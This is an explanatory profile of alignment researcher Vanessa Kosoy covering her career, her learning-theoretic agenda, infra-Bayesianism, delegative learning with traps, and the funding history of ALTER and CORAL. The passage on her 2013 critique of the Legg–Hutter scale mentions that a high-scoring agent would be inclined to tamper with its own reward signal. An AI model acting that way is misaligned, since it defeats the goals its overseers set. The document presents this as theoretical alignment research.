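# Vanessa Kosoy: from mathematics and software to independent AI alignment theory

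## Who is Vanessa Kosoy, and how did she come to work on AI alignment?

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician and former software engineer in Israel who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. According to her profile on the web forum LessWrong, she is research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), director of AI research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), and a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Her main work is the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme for building a theory of agents and alignment from the mathematics of learning.

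That programme belongs to agent foundations, a branch of alignment research in which researchers look for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason and choose. In an interview with Will Petillo around the end of 2023, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses those models to make long-term plans. The description covers both people and software, and would also cover aliens. She wants to replace this informal description with a formal definition and then work out what follows from it.

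### Mathematics and the software industry

Kosoy calls herself an autodidact, and as a child she expected to become a theoretical physicist. She earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then went to work in the software industry instead of academia. The Org, a website of professional profiles, lists a BSc in pure mathematics from Tel Aviv University and an MSc in computer science from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Kosoy mentioned only the bachelor's degree to Petillo, so The Org is the sole source for the master's degree and the names of the universities.

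Kosoy worked in algorithm engineering, mostly in computer vision, which uses programs to extract information from images. She was an algorithm engineer, a team leader and an R&D manager, had her own startup, and did consulting. In a LessWrong comment, she wrote that she had spent 16 years in the industry and that the startup was brief. The participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* give her affiliation in May 2015 as Metaqube, which she co-founded, according to The Org.

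She came away with a fairly warm view of industry. In the same comment, she wrote that she had met liars and megalomaniacs there, but also honest and talented people trying to build something useful. She thought it "pretty hard to avoid reality checks" when a team has to deliver a real product to real customers. Alignment theory has no customers to provide that check, and a theorem about ideal agents can be correct but still be about the wrong thing.

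### A chance reading

The move began with curiosity about mathematics. Kosoy told Petillo that she came across, "completely randomly", some work by the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason as generally as people do. The work didn't deal with risk or alignment. It attracted her because she saw that someone had a mathematical framework for AGI at all.

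Hutter's framework, AIXI, defines a perfect agent. It is still one of the starting points of Kosoy's programme, alongside the classical theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). At each step, the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent isn't told what process produces the observations, so it considers every program that could produce them. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 100 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one 110 bits long. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, and it is a formal version of Occam's razor.

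The agent then rules out programs that don't match its observations. If it has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the programs "alternate forever" and "alternate for six steps, then print only ones" both fit. The second takes longer to write down, so most of the remaining weight is on programs that predict another 0. To choose an action, the agent works out how much reward each possible plan would earn under each remaining program, averages the results by weight, takes the first step of the best plan, and then repeats the whole process.

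Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measuring scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In the usual notation, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Simple environments count for most, and AIXI is the agent with the highest score.

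No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Some of the programs in its prior run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance; this is the halting problem. Kosoy explained to Petillo that the difficulty lies in the computation a single hypothesis can require, which has no limit, rather than in the number of hypotheses. Efficient learning is possible even with a very large number of them. In a Markov decision process, for example, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. If a learner knows only that there are *n* states, the number of possible worlds grows exponentially with *n*, yet some algorithms learn efficiently by exploiting the structure of the problem.

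"Perfect" here refers only to power. When asked whether AIXI would be safe if someone could magically compute it, she said no, because somebody would still have to give it the right utility function (the rule that assigns each outcome a value), and that is a hard problem in itself.

### The argument that convinced her

Her reading on AGI led her to LessWrong, a forum about rationality that also became a main venue for discussing the dangers of AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the forum's creation to between 2006 and 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing the long series of essays that shaped its community. According to Kosoy, Yudkowsky had been talking about extinction risk from AI since 2000, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began as little more than Yudkowsky himself. With funding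 it took on other researchers, and for most of its history they tried to find a mathematical theory that would make advanced AI safe. Kosoy has written that she learned much of what she knows about the problem from Yudkowsky and the people around him, and she does not claim that she would have worked it out alone.

Besides the essays, mathematics helped convince her. She told Petillo that she likes to understand everything through mathematics, and that the danger "clicked" once she saw that the words in the argument could stand for mathematical objects. Values become a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. An agent becomes an optimiser of U, meaning a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of U given the agent's beliefs.

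That definition doesn't mention people. U could reward human happiness or the number of staples in existence, and the agent would form beliefs and compare plans in the same way. Getting better at those tasks makes the agent more effective at raising U but doesn't change U. The definition also doesn't limit the agent to human-level ability. The agent will care about people only if somebody includes that concern in U. Petillo recognised this as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any set of values, and Kosoy agreed that it was the same idea.

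The argument shows that enough intelligence doesn't automatically bring kindness, but it leaves open which utility functions real engineering will tend to produce. A reader could accept all of it and still expect developers to get U roughly right. Kosoy's reasons for expecting worse are separate and less secure. She holds that human values are a very small target because love, friendship and our particular sense of beauty came from accidents of evolution on one planet. Following Nate Soares of MIRI, she also argues that strong enough selection for success will eventually find capable agents, even with a crude search, because capability is useful almost everywhere. Evolution produced the human brain that way, but nothing comparable leads a search towards human values.

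Petillo objected that today's models learn from data that people produced. Kosoy granted that this helps, but she worried about what happens outside the data. An AI strong enough to defend people against other, dangerous AIs would need superhuman skill at modelling the world and planning in it, which is far beyond what imitating human text covers. She called it "extremely unclear" whether good behaviour would carry over that far. This is a judgement about how learning generalises, and the mathematics that first persuaded her does not settle it. She also accepts that people can answer the usual evidence, including the comparison with evolution, by saying that the cases differ. She hopes that a better theory will either strengthen the argument for danger or show that everyone can relax.

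### From posts to pay

By April 2013 she was publishing her own models on LessWrong. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, one of the first, describes problems with the Legg–Hutter scale. The scale puts no limit on an agent's computing resources. It treats the agent as outside the world, so no event there, such as a falling anvil, can damage it. It also defines success by the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the state of the world, so a high scorer with a naively chosen utility function would be inclined to tamper with its own reward signal.

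She added two complaints, marked as her own observations. First, a trivially simple agent is optimal for some utility functions, so a top score need not indicate anything people would call intelligence. Second, since natural selection produced human intelligence with limited resources, there should be a practical way to measure it, but a test that samples arbitrary programs would take far too many resources to run.

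To fix this, she proposed treating the agent's program as a decision made by somebody, perhaps a programmer or natural selection "deciding" on a genome. The program's intelligence is then the quality of that decision, which depends on the decision theory used to judge it. Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what one would expect on learning that it had been made. She objected that this credits a program for universes that were merely likely to contain it. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by its effects, and she objected that the resulting agents do badly when something in their world has predicted what they will do. She preferred a version of updateless decision theory, an idea under discussion on LessWrong, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before any evidence came in. She acknowledged in the post that she had no proof that an agent meeting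 her definition exists, and that her own two complaints remained unsolved.

In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, from February 2014, Kosoy listed the separation of agent and world among the most important faults of the Legg–Hutter scale, and she was still working on the problem eight years later. On episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), she illustrated it with the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. An agent of AIXI's type frames its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, so "all pixels black" is a very simple condition for it. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all pixels are black is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics, and the agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because nothing in physics singles out one camera.

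The posts brought invitations to workshops and other events. One of these may have been *MIRIx Tel-Aviv*, a local workshop on 18 July 2014 about probabilities for logical sentences and their use in "Updateless Intelligence Metrics", the subject of her posts. The announcement does not list the participants. From 29 to 31 May 2015, she was one of eleven people at MIRI's first introductory workshop on logical uncertainty in Berkeley, which dealt with how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or refute. Yudkowsky and Soares also attended. MIRI used these meetings to bring in researchers from different backgrounds and start projects with them.

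MIRI began paying Kosoy within months. After its summer fundraiser that year, it turned "research associate", until then a mostly unpaid role, into a paid one, and its *2015 in review* (2016) lists her among seven people who contributed under the new arrangement. Kosoy says MIRI told her she seemed to be doing nice work, "so maybe we will also pay you for it". The money let her spend less time on other things.

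Accounts of when she started alignment research differ by a few years, depending on what one counts. Introducing her on AXRP in March 2021, Filan (2021) said she had started about five years earlier, while an introduction in April 2022 put it at about seven. The later introduction fits the start of MIRI's payments in 2015, but both leave out at least two years of unpaid research in her free time. She began working on the research full-time only after the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, added its support to MIRI's, and she had done so by the time of the 2021 interview.

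## What research did she do at MIRI and with Alexander Appel?

MIRI's research associates did not have to move to Berkeley. In MIRI's 2015 review, Malo (2016) described them as researchers based at other institutions who spent "significant amounts of time" on its projects. Kosoy worked from Israel, and in 2019 she still signed a paper as an independent researcher, with a MIRI email address. For 2016 and 2017, MIRI (2016) planned for her to work on decision theory, naturalized induction (how an agent should learn about the physical world it is part of) and logical uncertainty. She had already written about the first two on LessWrong. Her first large piece of work as an associate came from her research on logical uncertainty, the subject of the 2015 workshop she attended in Berkeley.

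### Estimating what one cannot compute

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, open with a bet. A car drives past with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that roughly one number in ln *n* is prime near *n*, which gives about 0.06 here. You can also see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, and this raises the estimate to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. At 10 to 1 you need only a 9% chance to break even, so you accept. (You lose: the number is 271 × 28099.)

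Classical probability theory has no place for that 22%. It treats uncertainty as missing information, and the plate already contains all the information there is. What you lack is time to compute. The paper gives a definition of the best estimate available to a reasoner in that position. Take a yes-or-no question about strings of bits, and for each size *k* a probability distribution over the strings one might face. Let χ(x) be 1 if the answer for x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that outputs a number for each x, in time that grows no faster than some power of *k*. It is optimal if, for every rival program Q with the same kind of time limit,

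E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any power of *k*. P may still make large errors, as long as no fast program makes noticeably smaller ones. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends), then for some questions the optimal estimator outputs 1/2 every time. The answers are fixed, but no fast program can beat a coin toss.

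Kosoy and Appel proved that these estimates behave much as probabilities should. Under some technical conditions, the estimates are calibrated, so the answer is yes in about 30% of the cases with an estimate near 0.3. Estimates for mutually exclusive answers can be added. Estimates for two questions can be multiplied in one kind of case where a fast program can't use the answer to one question to help with the other.

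Kosoy and Appel proved that, with a looser error allowance, every such problem has an optimal estimator, provided the program receives a short hint for each problem size. The hint is the best short program for the job, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. No hint is needed for problems where a fast program can generate examples along with unbiased estimates of their answers. In that case, the estimator tries every short program on a sample of examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. This construction mainly shows that an optimal estimator exists and is less useful as a practical method. Showing that a practical estimator is optimal would require proving that no fast program can do better, which Kosoy and Appel expect to be difficult in many cases.

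MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), credits the framework to Kosoy alone. The June 2019 version of the paper adds Alexander Appel as an author, and the 115-page journal article, *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators* (2020), lists both Kosoy and Appel.

### The 2018 agenda and the problem of traps

In 2018 Kosoy published her own research programme, "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". She restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023), with somewhat different priorities but most of the original philosophy. There she lists AIXI's faults as a model of an agent and sets out research directions for fixing them.

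She also explains there why a theory of alignment has to be so broad. Suppose nobody understands some aspect of agency, and someone builds a powerful AI. If the AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect people from other AIs. If the AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned. The second conclusion rests on her view that human values are a small target, which the designers are likely to miss if they fail to account for even one large effect. Someone who thinks the target is bigger can accept a lot of ignorance about how an AI works.

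The programme measures success by regret, a concept from learning theory. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the expected reward of the learner, which must discover that environment. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round goes to zero, and it makes sense to say that the agent has learned.

Irreversible mistakes can make this test impossible to pass. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every round, while taking action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In the other, the two actions swap roles. An agent that starts without knowing which world it is in cannot experiment safely, and in at least one of the two worlds, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion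 to the number of rounds. Most earlier guarantees assumed that there were no traps, or allowed the agent to fall into them repeatedly during training. Neither approach works for surgery or for flying a spaceship if no simulation is good enough to train in.

Her remedy is to let the agent delegate on any round, so that an adviser acts in its place while the agent watches. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's habits, and it drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. Every so often it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action too. If so, the agent goes ahead, because the adviser is assumed never to enter a trap. Otherwise it delegates.

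The guarantee assumes that the worlds are Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and that the true one is on the agent's list. It also assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. If γ is the discount factor (the weight of the next round's reward relative to the present one), the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Total regret is then at most of the order of (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Leaving out constants, an agent that looks 10,000 rounds ahead loses about 1,000 units of reward and asks for help about 10 times. One that looks 100 million rounds ahead loses about a million units and asks about 100 times, so the loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

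However, the regret bound becomes informative only over very long horizons, because one of its factors grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is already 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The agent's settings must also suit a horizon chosen in advance. Finally, the bound requires an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake, which is a strong assumption in surgery.

### From Newcomb's problem to infra-Bayesianism

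The assumption that the true world is on the agent's list is called realizability, and Kosoy's best-known work is an attempt to do without it. She developed it with Appel, who writes on LessWrong as Diffractor. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020), Appel first planned to collect Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" into one short piece, but the mathematics did not work. Kosoy then found a more general object that covered the earlier ideas, and after five months they had a series of long posts, which began to appear in August 2020. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel expanded the proof sketches and wrote everything up. Appel called it a true joint effort that would not exist without both of them. Kosoy and Appel now refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* because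 their own notation is out of date.

Kosoy now motivates the theory with realizability, but she told Petillo that she came to it through logical uncertainty, which people had begun studying because of puzzles like Newcomb's problem. In it, a predictor called Omega offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega can simulate you and doesn't make mistakes. Taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever the second contains, so causal decision theory recommends it. But people who take only the second box leave with $1 million, while those who take both leave with $1,000.

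Kosoy sees this as hard because the agent cannot have an exact model of Omega. Omega simulates the agent, so an agent that simulated Omega would have to simulate itself simulating Omega, and so on without end. The same problem arises in any world that contains the agent or other agents of similar complexity, including the real one. The standard theorems showing that a Bayesian's predictions will converge on what happens assume realizability. Kosoy told Filan that without it there are no guarantees unless the world settles into a stable statistical pattern, and she thinks the interesting parts of the world don't.

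Her answer is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, in an endless string of bits, every even-numbered bit might be 0 while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the odd bits too, and those will be wrong. Kosoy and Appel instead use a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. ("Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.) Here it would contain every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, regardless of the probabilities for the odd bits. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities.

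Credal sets were already used in imprecise probability, a field with applications in economics. Kosoy describes the main novelty as connecting that field to reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions can't calculate a single expected reward for each policy, so it needs another way to choose. Infra-Bayesian agents find each policy's lowest expected reward across the set and pick the policy whose lowest value is highest. Kosoy and Appel call whatever selects the worst case "Murphy".

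Suppose slot machine A pays 1 with a probability that could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent that averages evenly over A's range values A at 0.55 and plays it. An agent that uses the worst-case rule values A at 0.3, so it plays B, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Another cautious rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the average loss per round compared with the better choice. An agent that follows this rule plays A, because playing A loses at most 0.2, if A's probability is 0.3, while playing B could lose 0.3, if A's probability is 0.8.

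An agent that always plans for the worst might never do anything useful, because some disaster is possible after almost any action. Kosoy's theory limits this pessimism by applying the worst case only within each hypothesis. The agent gives the hypotheses ordinary prior weights, which change as evidence comes in. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about machine A, one putting the probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other between 0.6 and 0.8. A's value is then the average of the two worst cases, 0.45, and the agent still prefers B. Once the weight on the more favourable hypothesis rises above two thirds, A's value passes B's 0.5 and the agent switches. The worst case is a lower bound, and the agent can expect to do better if nothing in the world is working against it.

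This is a good reply, but it relies on whoever writes the hypotheses to choose them well. The agent behaves much like a Bayesian if the sets are narrow, but no amount of evidence makes it bolder if it has only one very wide set.

Most of the new mathematics was needed to handle learning from evidence. Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction gives an example with a fair coin, which the agent sees before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no basis for giving odds on the two worlds. Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent simply forgets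 about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The fix is to record what the agent stood to gain in the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Each member of the set then consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant *b*, and the value of a reward function *f* under that member is λ·E_μ[f] + b. The constant is the value from branches that can no longer happen, and including it keeps the agent's choices after seeing evidence consistent with the plan it made beforehand.

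To handle Newcomb's problem, Kosoy and Appel let the credal set include every prediction Omega might have made, then add a fictional rule that the agent receives infinite reward, which they named Nirvana, if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy never picks a case with infinite reward, so the worst case is always one in which Omega was right. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. The agent never sees the rule fail, because Omega never errs. The trick looks contrived, but they later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an agent that plans for the worst treats an impossible outcome as infinitely good.

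Kosoy told Filan that this gives a formal version of updateless decision theory, previously only an informal idea. The result covers repeated versions of such problems and requires the agent's prior to include a suitable hypothesis. It fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Suppose the boxes are transparent, and Omega puts in the million only if you would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. If Omega predicts that you would take both, you never see the full box, so the prediction is never tested. Kosoy knew of two ways around this, using infinitely small probabilities or having the agent sometimes act at random, but considered both a little "hacky".

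Infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses another fault of AIXI, the one illustrated by Kosoy's example of the towel over the camera. She posted the theory in November 2021, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place in it, and also cover the results of computations. The agent finds itself by working out where the universe is running its program. Its goals can then concern what happens in the universe, including which programs run there, and not only what reaches its sensors. Kosoy later built an alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, on this theory.

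### The first working agent

All of this was theoretical until May 2026, when Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learner (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Neither Kosoy nor Appel is among the paper's fifteen authors, who collaborated through the research programme SPAR.

Their agent stores only the corner points of its convex set, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner. On each round, it finds the lowest value of each candidate policy on a list, acts on the policy whose lowest value is highest, and updates the corners. The designers decide which uncertainties the agent averages over with prior weights and which it handles by assuming the worst case. When the agent averaged over all of them, its results exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments,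 as the theory requires.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box held $1 and the other held $10 or nothing. Taking only the other box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. It had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test was of its decision rule and involved no learning.

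A more revealing experiment used two slot machines. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst case about whether its world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that it was.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
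|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in the dangerous setting, and did far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The machines differ by 0.4 per pull there, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse one 99 times. This result illustrates the pessimism objection. Kosoy's reply doesn't help here, because the designers had the agent assume the worst about whether the setting was dangerous instead of giving that possibility a prior weight. If they had given it one, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian again, just as vulnerable to a wrong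 guess.

The program handles only problems with a small set of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so an action never affects which situation the agent faces next. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues have begun work on decisions with several steps, which an agent would have to handle in order to plan.

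## How was the work funded, and how did it grow into a group?

Kosoy's second funder, after MIRI, was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In November 2020 it gave her $100,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, and she went full-time soon afterwards. The grant was the largest of the ten in that application round and made up more than a quarter of the money awarded.

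Oliver Habryka, who evaluated her application, gave his reasons for supporting it in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). He did not fully understand the agenda, so he relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, which were strongly positive. Almost all of these researchers thought her direction was worth pursuing and funding, though not all thought it was the most promising in the field. Habryka had also benefited from her work on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one, and he admired her critiques of other people's research. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round because he had found very few people who could make progress on the central problems of alignment.

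The fund later gave her another $100,000. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the grants made from January 2022 to April 2023. The grant paid half of her stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so the stipend came to about $100,000 a year. Habryka evaluated this grant too. He had still engaged relatively little with the core of the agenda, and had not found anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply. He guessed that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions in how people expect machine intelligence to work, but had little confidence in this.

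Both decisions therefore rested largely on what other researchers said about her. This is good evidence that her peers respected the work, but weaker evidence that the theory is on the right track. The group of referees was small, and some came from MIRI, which was already paying her.

### ALTER and the FTX money

Kosoy's stipend supported only her. Her first chance to hire someone came through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit that works on reducing catastrophic risks. Its director, David Manheim, wrote in ALTER's mid-2022 update that he had started founding it the year before. It incorporated in March 2022 as a spin-off of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*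 also names Manheim as the founder. Kosoy was on the board by April 2022 and helped translate the website, but the record does not show that she co-founded ALTER. She did not join the staff until 2024.

Most of what ALTER does has little to do with her mathematics. Manheim works on biosecurity and on international standards for AI, including one on human oversight. ALTER has also campaigned for years to have iodine added to Israeli table salt, and a bill to require it reached the Knesset in December 2024.

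Two effective altruism funds, one of them the LTFF, provided ALTER's start-up money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave it a grant for most of its operations over the next 18 months. A separate FTX grant was to pay for a mathematician to work on Kosoy's agenda. ALTER hired one, and FTX collapsed that November with a shortfall of $8 billion.

Manheim immediately decided to treat the money as lost, since the people FTX had defrauded had a better claim to it. ALTER moved what remained to a separate account. Because ALTER had taken money from FTX, its bank also stopped it from receiving funds from international organisations, so for a time it could not collect grants that other funders had already promised. Meanwhile, ALTER needed another way to pay the mathematician working with Kosoy. It eventually reached a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy administrators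 and returned everything unspent, about two thirds of the initial grant. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* puts the total from FTX at $320,000, most of which was returned.

The replacement came from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks one of them to decide where it all goes. By mid-2023 ALTER had been promised enough to pay a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda. Later that year Lightspeed Grants gave $316,900 specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment. This was part of a combined award of $339,900, with the other $23,000 coming from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. ALTER then had money for Kosoy's mathematics but none for new projects in other areas.

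### From a sister project to CORAL

Much of the hiring then moved to a new project in the United States, which took over the earlier money for an additional researcher and paid for work on the agenda outside Israel. Its fiscal sponsor is AshGro, an American organisation that receives and administers the money so that the project does not need its own legal entity. The project hired Gergely Szucs around the end of 2023 and Alexander Appel, Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism, in the first half of 2024.

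The group has had several easily confused names. ALTER at first called it ALTER-US. A donation page calls it the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* and lists Kosoy as adviser and manager of the research, Szucs and Appel as employees, and Manheim as the person running operations. Another page describes its purpose in the same words but calls it the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* and gives an address in Wilmington, Delaware. Kosoy now uses the name CORAL.

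In 2024, while MIRI was shifting its focus away from mathematical research, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding the work through its Safeguarded AI programme. AshGro holds the contract, and ALTER is a subcontractor that employs Kosoy in Israel and provides a little of Manheim's time. As principal investigator, Kosoy is responsible for the research and also manages the team in America. At the end of 2024, almost all the income ALTER had for 2025 came from this work and a contract with the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Together they covered most of its budget through September, and ALTER did not know whether the contract income would continue past October.

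ALTER (2025) described Kosoy's team as a separate organisation by the middle of that year, with ALTER still helping with administration. Szucs left at about the same time to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment, leaving Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy named the two of them as the team in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. She sought money to hire a third researcher for about a year, including salary, employment costs, administration and travel to conferences, but received no donations.

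In the request, Kosoy put the previous year's spending at about $400,000. The money came from ARIA, the LTFF, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures. MIRI and the LTFF made their grants to her personally, so the $400,000 covers all of the research and is somewhat more than the group's own budget. It also isn't necessarily the cost of two people, because Szucs may have been on the payroll for part of that year.

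According to ALTER (2026), funding from ARIA, Britain's AI Security Institute and the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy covers Kosoy's salary and her research team until about the end of 2027. Her salary still passes through ALTER, although the research is now "substantively separate" from it.

### Finding people who can do the mathematics

Kosoy told Manifund's donors that the most likely problems were failing to find a suitable researcher and hiring one who turned out not to be skilled enough. Past experience gave her reason to worry about both.

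Kosoy first tried to train people some time after she published the 2018 agenda, while she was still the only person working on it. In *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, she offered about four hours a week of mentoring. Sixteen people contacted her. She accepted three, and all of them dropped out within a few months. When asked later about the outcome, she said that she might be a poor mentor, that she might have chosen the wrong candidates, that there might have been no suitable ones, or that it might just have been bad luck.

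Two paid jobs were advertised in 2022. In March, MIRI sought someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to category theorists and explained that the aim was to produce teaching materials, such as a textbook and exercises, for a theory that only a few people could follow. In April, Kosoy advertised the research post that FTX paid for in ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, but they had to have proved original, nontrivial theorems. They could live almost anywhere and choose their own problem, as long as Kosoy thought it important enough. Her list of problems included "antitraining", or how to stop an AI from learning about certain subjects while it learns about others, and how to learn in worlds with traps, the irreversible mistakes that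 she had studied in 2019.

The salary was $60,000 to $180,000, based on what American academics earn. When a commenter asked who the ideal hire would be, the suggested names were Maria-Florina Balcan and Constantinos Daskalakis, two leading theoretical computer scientists. Another commenter pointed out that both probably already earned more than that and had tenure and some of the world's best graduate students. The position was hard to fill because people who could clearly do the work tended to have good jobs, and several of those who inquired had no research record yet.

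The advertisement also asked for someone who could get results "with minimal or no guidance". A year later, ALTER reported that its initial hire for the agenda had not been "as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give future researchers more of her time, and to hire them only once she understood what they specifically planned to do. This suggests that she at least partly blamed the arrangement. Her plan also makes it harder for the group to grow, since every new researcher takes time from the one person who knows the whole programme.

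By then she was already running a competition to find people who could work independently. In September 2022 ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each member of a panel would give each finalist up to four points, for a maximum of 16. The highest-scoring finalist would win the prize if they scored at least 12. Kosoy said she was holding the competition mainly to hire from among the winners. ALTER did not report a winner in its next four updates.

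She had more success with MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, she wanted applicants who could prove difficult theorems, turn a vague idea into a rigorous problem, and find out for themselves what earlier mathematicians had done. Applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems to get in. Those she accepted met with her as a group by video for an hour a week, could message her in a shared chat between meetings, and got detailed comments on their drafts.

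In October 2023, Kosoy recruited for another round of scholars in *Agent Foundations track in MATS*. By then, one of her scholars from the winter of 2022 had a long-term position working on her agenda. Her scholars' work the following year included a study of the time complexity (how quickly the number of steps grows as the input gets longer) of deterministic "string machines", a model of computation from her agenda. It also included a piece on "infra-Bayesian haggling", or how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain with each other. Both take up questions Kosoy had already raised, so they are better evidence that she can train people to extend her programme than that others will start new lines of research within it.

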